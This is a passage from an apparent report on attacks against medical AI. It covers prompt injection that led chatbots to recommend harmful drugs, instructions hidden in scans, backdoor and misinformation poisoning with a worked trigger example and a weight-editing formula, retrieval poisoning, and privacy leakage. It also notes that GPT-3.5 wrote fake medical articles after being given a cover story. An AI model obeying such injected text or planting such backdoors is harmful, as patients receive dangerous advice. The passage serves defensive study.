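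These attacks treat pixels as independent numbers, and the results can look like static. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator instead. Their program compresses the film, adds noise, and has the generator remove the noise, guided by a short text prompt that includes a placeholder word with no fixed meaning. The program adjusts the prompt's representation until the classifier mislabels the rebuilt film, without changing the generator or the classifier. The altered film still looks like an X-ray because the generator has learned what images look like.

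The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased film above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For a DenseNet that looks for 15 chest conditions, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.49. FGSM lowered it to 0.52 and PGD to 0.56, but the comparison between methods is not very informative because the team may not have run these older attacks at full strength. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM within the same budget, yet it did less here, and in another test both barely affected a ResNet.

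| Source | Model and task | Attack and budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | ResNet-50, collapsed lung on X-rays | PGD, 0.02 | 94.9% | 0% |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Same | PGD on a substitute model, 0.02 | 94.9% | 15.1% |
| Pramana and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, questions about X-rays | PGD, test budget not given | 92.2% | 23.5% |
| *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* | DenseNet121, three possible answers | One gradient step, 0.021 | 89.3% | 62.0% |
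| Pal and colleagues | DenseNet, 15 chest conditions | Image generator, no fixed limit per pixel | AUROC 0.83 | AUROC 0.49 |

### Prompt injection in medical advice

When the target is a language model, the attacker's change is text, which the attacker can write without gradients or mathematics. The same formal argument applies, because TLS delivers the admission note with whatever instructions someone has put in it.

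Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated conversations between a patient and a model in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open). They wrote 12 scenarios, each with a harmful or useless treatment for the attack to promote. The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), three times with an injection and three times without, producing 108 injected and 108 control dialogues.

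In the injected dialogues, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. In the milder scenarios, these instructions used the patient's details to make the treatment sound reasonable. In most of the dangerous ones, they included fabricated evidence, such as a fake meta-analysis or guideline. The attack counted as a success if the model recommended the treatment in its next main answer.

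It succeeded in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%). Models made a similar recommendation in 4 of the 108 controls. The GPT and Gemini models gave in every time, while Claude 3 Haiku resisted six times out of 36, including all three attempts with thalidomide. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 dialogues still contained the bad recommendation. (The study also breaks its results down by severity of harm, but the number of trials at each level doesn't match the list of scenarios, so the overall figures are more reliable.)

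In an October 2025 follow-up, the team tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of the time. Code running in the browser added hidden instructions to the user's first message before sending it. The attack succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts on GPT-5, 5 of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 5 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the injection.

Malicious code in a patient's browser can change a message before the browser encrypts it. The connection is secure, but the model still receives the attacker's words. An attacker who controls the browser doesn't need to fool the model, however, because the same code could rewrite the answer on the patient's screen. Adversarial inputs matter more when the attacker controls only some of the text that the model reads.

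*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes attacks on a medical workflow through free-text fields in a patient's record, through the data attached to stored X-rays, and through fields that the user's software sends to the server. The third route disappeared when the server built the prompt itself and left those fields out. The other two remained because the task requires the model to read the record.

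Other recent tests suggest that such indirect attacks are somewhat weaker than direct ones. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested medical agents built on models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks in the user's request generally worked better than attacks hidden in retrieved notes or the output of other software. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark run on 13 models, distinguishes merely following the attacker from giving an answer that could seriously harm a patient. When the attack came through retrieved text, a larger share of the failures were of moderate severity. Newer models have since replaced the flagships in these tests, so current success rates may differ.

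### Instructions hidden in medical images

Text can also reach a model through an image. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024) asked four vision-language models to describe CT, MRI and ultrasound images from nine patients with clearly visible liver lesions. They put the malicious instruction in the accompanying text in some tests and wrote it into the image in others, sometimes in tiny letters or in dark grey on black, which a person looking at the scan would probably miss. One hidden instruction was to name the organ but state that it looked healthy.

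| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 57% |
| Reka Core | 26% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 89% |

The faint and tiny instructions worked about as well as the plainly visible ones. An instruction hidden in an earlier image from the same conversation did less harm. The models tested were general-purpose ones from 2024 that missed between a fifth and a half of obvious lesions even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them to read scans. Still, the attack needed far less skill than PGD, because anyone who can add a line of dark text to an image could do it without knowing which model will read the scan.

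### Are these attacks practical in a clinic?

Critics have long objected that nobody would attack a hospital this way. Some of the objections are strong, at least for attacks on images.

An outsider must get into the scanner's workstation or the upload computer to alter a film before encryption, and an intruder with that much access has simpler options. Mirsky and colleagues fooled both the radiologists and the AI model by adding forged tumours to CT scans. Pal and colleagues suggest that an attacker might alter films before they reach the model, compromise the image-processing systems or change data in transit. Properly configured encryption blocks changes in transit.

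Insiders already have access, which is why Finlayson and colleagues concentrated on fraud. In their main example, an insurer pays for skin lesion surgery only if a classifier confirms that it is needed, and a dishonest dermatologist adds noise to borderline images so that the classifier always agrees. Submitting another patient's melanoma image would be riskier, because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could check for a mismatch or a duplicate. An image with adversarial noise can still be identified as the patient's own. Insurers could also add noise to mildly positive images to avoid paying for treatment.

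Fraud is a real motive for these attacks. One estimate put the cost of healthcare fraud in the United States in 2011 as high as $272 billion. But the scenario depends on insurers using image classifiers to approve claims, and in 2019 Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that he could find no examples of this. He called the image attacks hypothetical and thought adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern in medical machine learning. He also expected cheats to prefer subtler methods, such as choosing the most favourable of several genuine images. He thought sabotage meant to hurt patients was unlikely, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

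Finlayson did consider the manipulation of billing codes realistic. Doctors and hospitals already look for combinations of codes that insurers' software will approve, and he argues that this is an adversarial attack, if a technically boring one. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that such "attacks" closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that treating them as a threat may do more harm than good. A doctor who rewords a claim because the software wrongly rejects a necessary treatment is manipulating the model's input, but also correcting its mistake. This is a good reason not to assume an input is malicious just because someone wrote it with the model in mind.

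There is also little evidence of these attacks outside the laboratory. In 2019 the Berkman Klein Center, where two of Finlayson's co-authors worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in the wild. The 2025 and 2026 studies described above are also experiments. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it seems, because a successful attack would be hard to notice. The altered film passes every integrity check, and the classifier's wrong answer looks like the ordinary errors it makes on clean films. Still, without known cases, it is difficult to argue that a hospital should spend money on preventing these attacks before fixing weak passwords.

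Clinician review is probably the best protection against attacks on images, because these attacks are designed to leave the film looking the same to a human. Only one clinician assessed Pal and colleagues' altered films, and kept the same interpretation for 95.9% of them in the single-condition test and 73.8% in the multi-condition test. About a quarter of the films in the multi-condition test had therefore changed enough to alter a human's reading, so some of the model's "errors" may have been reasonable responses to a different picture.

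Review works only if the clinician reads the film independently and in time. If the hospital uses the classifier to decide which films a radiologist reads first, an attack that makes a pneumonia look normal could send that film to the bottom of the queue. The radiologist would still find the pneumonia, but perhaps hours later.

Prompt injection is the more practical attack. A patient can write on an intake form and an outside clinic can send a referral letter, and neither needs to break into anything. The motives are also more ordinary. A patient might want opioids, and a supplement company would benefit if a model recommended its ginseng. Review is weaker too, because clinicians use a summary to avoid reading the whole record. If a line in the admission note causes the model to leave out a penicillin allergy, the summary will look complete, and the clinician will have no particular reason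 to check the original note.

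## Why does an encrypted training set still carry poison?

A patient who hides an instruction in an intake form can distort the summaries that draw on that form, but false records planted in the training archive can affect every patient the model is later used for, including those whose own records are genuine.

### How a false record changes a model

Training is a long series of small corrections. For the linear pneumonia classifier described earlier, the standard correction after each film is

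$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - p)\,x_i$$

$w_i$ is the weight on pixel *i*, and $x_i$ is the pixel's value. The label *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for normal, *p* is the model's current predicted probability of pneumonia, and η sets the step size. The update raises the weights on bright pixels if the label is higher than the prediction and lowers them if it is lower, whether or not the label is correct.

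The crudest attack is label flipping, where the attacker changes "pneumonia" to "normal" on some films. Each flipped film pushes the model's weights in the wrong direction, but correctly labeled pneumonia films push them back. The attacker therefore has to flip many labels, which makes the model less accurate at reading ordinary films, and a test on correctly labeled ones will show this.

A trigger backdoor avoids that problem:

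1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in a corner that is black on ordinary films.
2. They add the square to some pneumonia films and label those films "normal". *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which describes this kind of attack on a chest X-ray classifier, poisons only films that don't already carry the target label, so that the false label teaches the model something.
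3. The hospital trains as usual. On a clean film the corner pixels are 0, so the correction leaves their weights alone. On a poisoned film they are 1 and the label is too low, so their 16 weights fall every time.
4. Once the model is in use, anyone who can put the square on a film can turn a pneumonia into a "normal".

Suppose η is 0.001 and the model gives a certain pneumonia film a probability of 0.82. If the other weights stay where they are, one pass through 250 similar poisoned films brings the probability for the version with the square down to 0.33, and three passes bring it down to 0.10. The version without the square stays at 0.82. The number of clean films doesn't enter into the calculation, because clean films never touch those 16 weights. (Deep networks share weights between features, so the separation is less neat there.)

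*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping and backdoors on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every test and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points, even in tests that poisoned a fifth of the training set. Random forests had the best accuracy on clean images but were among the easiest models to backdoor.

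In the attack above, a radiologist who rechecked a poisoned film would see that its label was wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this a dirty-label attack and contrasts it with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to films that really are normal. Every label is then correct, but the model can still learn to associate the trigger with "normal". Clean-label attacks are harder, because the model could learn the class from its genuine signs and ignore the trigger. Many earlier methods needed extra training or optimisation to find a strong enough trigger, but *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a pattern computed from a fixed formula, without a second model or access to the rest of the training data.

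Language models mostly learn without labels. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, software adjusts the weights to make each next word in the training text more probable. An article that recommends a useless drug therefore makes the model slightly more likely to recommend it. A text backdoor works like the white square. The attacker writes documents in which an unusual phrase always comes before the behaviour they want. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on four smaller clinical models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital.

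### False before the first hash

Decrypting a training set restores the same data that was encrypted, including any false labels. If a label was already false when the hospital first hashed or signed the record, the hash or signature check will still pass at training time.

These checks do catch poison that arrives later. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an address that has expired and put a different picture there. In this "split-view" attack, anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets an image its compilers never saw. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, this way at roughly $60. A list that included a hash of each original image would expose the swap.

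So it matters who could have falsified a record before the hospital took its first hash. Poisoned data can enter the example hospital's training set in at least six ways.

| Entry point | What someone could plant | What a matching hash shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner staff | A faint pattern or small marker on chosen films | The film is the one the workstation saved |
| Authors of notes, including outside clinics and patients who fill in forms | False statements, or a trigger phrase repeated across many notes | Nobody has edited the note since its author filed it |
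| Annotators who label films or rate summaries | Wrong labels, or high ratings for bad summaries | The label is the one the annotator chose |
| Public web text | Fake articles and studies | The text is what the crawler collected |
| Downloaded models | A backdoor or false facts already in the weights | The file is the one the uploader published |
| Retrieval databases | A false guideline, or a film paired with the wrong report | The entry is the one somebody added |

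Few people control both the films and the labels. A technician can mark films but usually can't label them, so a clean-label attack is the natural choice. An annotator can't alter films but could use something already in them as the trigger, for example by labelling every film that shows a certain kind of pacemaker "normal". An analyst who assembles the training set may be able to change both.

Someone with no access to the hospital can most easily poison a model through public text. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then described it as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the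 false information as painfully obvious. A chatbot can pick up such papers in training or by searching the web when someone asks, so the case isn't clear evidence of poisoned training, but it shows how easily false medical text can get into a chatbot's answers.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Until recently, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the share of the training set the attacker controlled. That made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a modern training set is far more text than most attackers could plant.

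*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training set. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

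Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was therefore no better protected, even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

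The team found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The other was added during fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training on chosen examples. A hospital is much more likely to fine-tune a language model than to train one from scratch. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

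None of these backdoors is clinical. If the hospital's summariser produced gibberish, the clinician would notice at once and read the note instead. To leave out a penicillin allergy, the model would have to recognise the allergy, drop it and still write a fluent summary. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. The largest model they tested is also small by today's standards.

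They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Two papers from 2026 point in different directions, though they planted their backdoors at different stages:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one design of backdoor, planted in pretraining, survived all the later stages of clean training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. A second design was much weaker. The poison was 0.1% of the training data, about 29 times the share in Souly and colleagues' smallest model and 600 times the share in their largest. The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and at 4 billion parameters their average benchmark score after pretraining was 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean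 model.
- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (about 90 examples) was enough for a success rate above 90%. But a clean round of preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, deactivated the backdoor.

A hospital that downloads a model and trains it further on clean data might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but relying on this would be unwise.

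### Medical misinformation in web text

An attacker who only wants to spread a false belief doesn't need a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated such an attack using The Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

The team first had to generate the misinformation. OpenAI had built GPT-3.5 to refuse such requests, but it produced the articles when the team said they would help to fight misinformation. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* puts the cost of 50,000 fake articles at under $100. It also sorts The Pile's sources by how easily a stranger could add to them. It lists open web crawls, GitHub, discussion sites and video subtitles as vulnerable, and PubMed and patents as stable. It also lists Wikipedia as stable because its editors police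 it, although Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, describes hiding fake articles in a web page's code, where human readers wouldn't see them but a crawler would still collect them.

The first poisoned models had 1.3 billion parameters, and fake medical articles made up 0.5% or 1% of their training text. These models produced more harmful content on the chosen subjects and, as TechSpot reports, on medical subjects that the articles hadn't covered. The team then tried smaller shares, and the smallest with a significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a 4-billion-parameter model. According to details Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, 2,000 articles on vaccines, which made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens and cost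 $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That is probably 4.8 percentage points, since the team judged hundreds of passages by hand, too few to detect a relative rise of 4.8%.

The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so few of their questions would test the planted claims. But those are the scores a hospital is likely to see when it chooses a model.

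The models were small and had no training in following instructions, so they were much cruder than anything a hospital would use. The team tested them by having them complete fragments, such as a vaccine's name followed by "may cause". The harm did not fall significantly when the team added a warning to the prompt, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts or fine-tuned the models on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, the team acknowledges in the supplement that results might differ for models trained to follow instructions.

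It isn't clear how this attack scales. The team estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, still for under $100, assuming that the *share* of poison is what matters. If Souly and colleagues' results apply, 2,000 might be enough. The team's assumption seems safer here, for the reason the linear example suggests. The clean text never contains a trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it, but it does contain many statements about vaccines, most of them true.

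### Poisoned fine-tuning and edited weights

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) came closer to clinical work in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* by using real patients' notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They had a model write harmful advice about each patient, which discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary tests. Then they fine-tuned other models on this advice. The table shows how often two of those models made each recommendation.

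| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean fine-tuning | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean fine-tuning | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Benchmark scores again did little to reveal the poisoning. On two of three medical question sets, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored within four points of the clean ones. The largest gap was on the third, where the version trained on dangerous drug advice scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%. But another clean version scored 61.6% on the same questions, so 61.2% would not have looked unusual.

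This attack needs far more poison than a backdoor does. The harm grew with the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. An attacker who can poison that much of the data largely controls the fine-tuning. The poisoned models also gave bad advice to patients in general, not only when a trigger appeared, so a hospital that counted recommendations would notice a steep fall in those for vaccination.

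An attacker can skip the training data and edit the weights. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this to several open models of the time. Their method treats a layer of the network as a lookup table, a matrix *W* that turns a "key" vector *k* (say, for aspirin) into a "value" vector that carries what the model associates with it. To make the key produce a false value *v\**, a simplified version of the edit is

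$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Now $W'k = v^{*}$, while any input at right angles to *k* gives the same output as before, so the damage can stay narrow. Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, changing about 1.1% of the weights. The models repeated the false facts even when the team reworded the question, and their perplexity on ordinary text didn't change.

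Hospitals would encounter a poisoned model through sharing, because research groups download open models, fine-tune them and upload the results for others to use. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, in which an edited copy of the open model GPT-J was put on the public Hugging Face site. A hospital that downloaded this copy and checked it against the hash on the same page would have confirmed only that the edited file had arrived intact.

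### Poisoned retrieval databases

If the hospital's summariser searches a vector store for relevant notes or guidelines and adds them to its prompt, an attacker can poison its answers without tampering with its training. Planting a document that looks like a guideline but gives a false dose is enough. Unlike a prompt injection, the document needn't contain an instruction. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that one such attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question.

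Poisoning had smaller effects in tests on medical images. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, added pairs of X-rays and reports that contradicted each other but that the search software treated as matching. This lowered a medical vision-language model's F1 score on questions about chest X-rays from 58.0 to 47.1. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Poisoning only the text lowered the score to 53.7, and poisoning only the images did no harm.

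*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested GPT-4o on true-or-false questions about chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 67.4% without retrieval, 89.6% with a clean database and 77.9% under the stronger of two attacks, which erased about half of the gain from retrieval. This kind of poison is the easiest to remove once someone finds it, because the hospital can delete the entry without retraining anything.

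### Evidence and guesswork about healthcare

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, whatever the size of the training set.

Many of the experiments behind that conclusion did not involve healthcare. The evidence for language models in clinical documentation comes from standard language datasets. The evidence for radiology and pathology includes some medical images but comes largely from CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs. The main reference for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, is a 2018 paper that predates them by about two years. We can reasonably expect medical models to behave similarly because they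 use the same architectures and training methods, but this is an inference.

The paper then describes eight hypothetical attacks. The detection times are the team's own judgement. The team gives none of the scenarios a "high" confidence rating, which is reserved for those with direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

| Target | What the attacker plants | Estimated time to detection | Team's confidence |
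|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier | 250–300 X-rays | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | 100–200 biased feedback examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that several hospitals train together | Poisoned updates from one hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Transcription software and every model trained on its notes | Scripted visits by 200–500 paid fake patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
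| Organ allocation | 500–1,000 altered records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | 300–500 altered records | Over a year | Low |
| A vendor's medical model | 1,000–2,000 samples | Over a year | Medium |

The abstract lists the detection times among the results, next to the experimental figures, so a reader could easily take them for measurements. Nobody has timed the discovery of a poisoned clinical model, because there is no documented case to time. (The team also argues that privacy law slows detection, which is a separate question.)

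The experiments on small numbers of poisoned samples also don't show that the pneumonia scenario would work, with about 250 poisoned films among a million making the classifier miss pneumonia in patients from one demographic group. Those experiments mostly used triggers that clean data don't contain. A demographic group, unlike a white square, appears throughout the clean data. If the group supplies a tenth of the films and one in twenty of those shows pneumonia, the archive holds 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia films from that group, 20 for every poisoned one. A hidden marker on the film would be a more plausible trigger, but the attacker would also have to get the marker onto later patients' films.

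The paper is more convincing about who could carry out an attack. Radiology technicians, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add to training data as part of their jobs, without breaking into anything. The paper also rightly notes that a hospital that builds its own models is still vulnerable, since its own staff supply the data and it will probably start from someone else's pretrained model.

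### What a random audit would find

Suppose a technician has planted 250 poisoned films in an archive of a million, and the hospital checks 1,000 films chosen at random. If *N* is the size of the archive, *K* the number of poisoned films and *n* the number checked, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned film is very nearly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K} = 1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22$$

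So the audit has a 78% chance of missing the attack. The hospital would have to check about 12,000 films to have a 95% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned.

A radiologist may see a poisoned film without recognising it. If the radiologist spots only half of the poisoned films in the sample, the 22% falls to about 12%, and with a clean-label attack there is no wrong label to spot. Ordinary labelling mistakes also make poison harder to recognise. If 1% of the archive's labels are wrong by accident, the sample will contain about ten of them, and one more "normal" label on a film with pneumonia will look like another mistake.

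Poisoned films are harder to find in a bigger archive. In an archive of 10,000 films, the same audit would turn up about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, and the radiologist would probably notice the repeated white square. Adding 990,000 clean films hides the poisoned ones from the audit, but does little to weaken the backdoor if its strength depends on the number of poisoned films rather than their proportion.

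Finding one poisoned film is much more useful if the archive records who supplied each film. If the technician's account uploaded 20,000 films, including all 250 poisoned ones, checking 1,000 films from that account would turn up about a dozen more.

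## What can leak from a model whose data and traffic are encrypted?

Training copies information from records into a model's weights, which is how poisoned films affect the model and how details of real patients can leak from it. The key management service can block a clinician's access to another patient's film, but it doesn't control access to what the model learned from that film. Anyone allowed to query the model gets answers that depend on its training data. TLS encrypts those answers in transit, but they are decrypted for the person who asked.

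### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The result can reveal a diagnosis. If a hospital trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour attended the clinic.

Training pulls the model's prediction for each film towards that film's label, so the model tends to be more confident about films it trained on than about similar new ones. An attacker who already has a patient's record can submit it and guess that it was in the training data if the model's confidence is unusually high. To learn what counts as unusual, the attacker can train "shadow" models on other data and compare their confidence on records included in training and records left out. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security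 Auditors* (2026) warns that small hospital datasets make the attack easier, because models trained on them tend to memorise more.

Even a fairly good test of whether someone was in the training data produces mostly false alarms if few of the people tested were in it. Suppose the test flags 10% of members and 1% of everyone else, and an attacker tries it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members. It flags 10 members and 99 others. The attack is more useful when the attacker already suspects that a particular person is a member.

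Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, found little leakage of this kind in EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in a patient's record. They scored 10,000 records, some from the training data and some held out, by the probability the model assigned to the least expected codes in each. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also assumed an attacker with 1,024 entries from the patient's history, which few real attackers would have. The result is reassuring about this model, but it is weaker evidence about models trained on much smaller groups of patients.

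The team also checked whether the model would reveal a stigmatised diagnosis left out of the prompt. Given only demographic details, it did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it reached 0.72 to 0.75. Some of this is ordinary medical inference. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and a doctor might have suspected the same. Whether the model memorised a diagnosis or inferred it matters for fixing the model, but the patient's privacy is breached in both cases.

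### Extraction of memorised text

A language model can learn some training passages well enough to reproduce them when a prompt supplies the beginning.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct-8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose patients. They left names and dates in the records to measure how many the model would reproduce. Across 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, consisting of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

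The model repeats training text more often when the attacker already has more of the record. With a 50-token prompt, 2.3% of responses matched the training record for at least 30 tokens in a row, compared with 28.2% with a 500-token prompt. But even before fine-tuning, the model produced such matches 7.2% of the time with the longer prompt, so some of them are probably stock phrases that appear in many notes.

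Removing identifiers before training would prevent much of this leakage, though probably not all of it. The team read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the training records and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of addiction. Stopping training early is also only a partial solution. In a second model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy didn't peak until the seventh.

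In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, on radiology reports and asked it to complete one of them. It reproduced a patient's measurement, 24 × 17 mm. In other cases it went on to output the next patient's report. A clinician who used such a model to finish a report could see another patient's findings without attempting an attack.

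### Reconstruction of notes from embeddings

The hospital's summariser finds relevant notes by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Notes about similar things have similar embeddings. Even if a vector store holds only these numbers, someone who obtains them may be able to turn them back into text.

An attack called vec2text does so by guessing and correcting. One model produces a first guess at the text. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding service and compares the result with the stolen embedding, and a second model revises the guess:

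$$\hat{x}^{\,t+1} = C\left(e,\ \phi(\hat{x}^{\,t}),\ \hat{x}^{\,t}\right)$$

Here *e* is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding service, $\hat{x}^{\,t}$ is the current guess and *C* is the correcting model. The attacker stops when the guess's embedding no longer gets closer to *e*.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained this attack on about 8.8 million web passages. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. They tested the attack on embeddings of 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters and recovered 47.4% of the prompts exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. For general prompts the figure was 24.5%. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many used stock wording such as "What are the symptoms of...", whereas an admission note is much longer and less predictable.

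Attempts to recover clinical text from its embeddings have had mixed results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used a ready-made version of vec2text to recover 49.9% of patients' surnames from the embeddings of 1,000 synthetic clinical records. They recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes, which were full of doctors' shorthand. The team attributes the difference to how closely the text resembles the attack model's training data, so an attacker who trained a model on clinical notes would probably do better. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a new attack model for each embedding service.

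A hospital can add random noise to embeddings before storing them, but search depends on the same information that the noise destroys. In one example from *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), two standard methods hid a patient's age but kept only 11% of the sentence's original semantic similarity. A method that concentrates the noise on sensitive concepts also hid the age and kept 62%. Restricting read access to the vector store as strictly as access to the notes seems a better first step.

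### Model copying

An authorised user can copy a model without ever reading the encrypted file that holds its weights. For the linear pneumonia classifier described earlier, this takes only simple algebra. The service returns a probability *p*, from which the attacker can recover the score:

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

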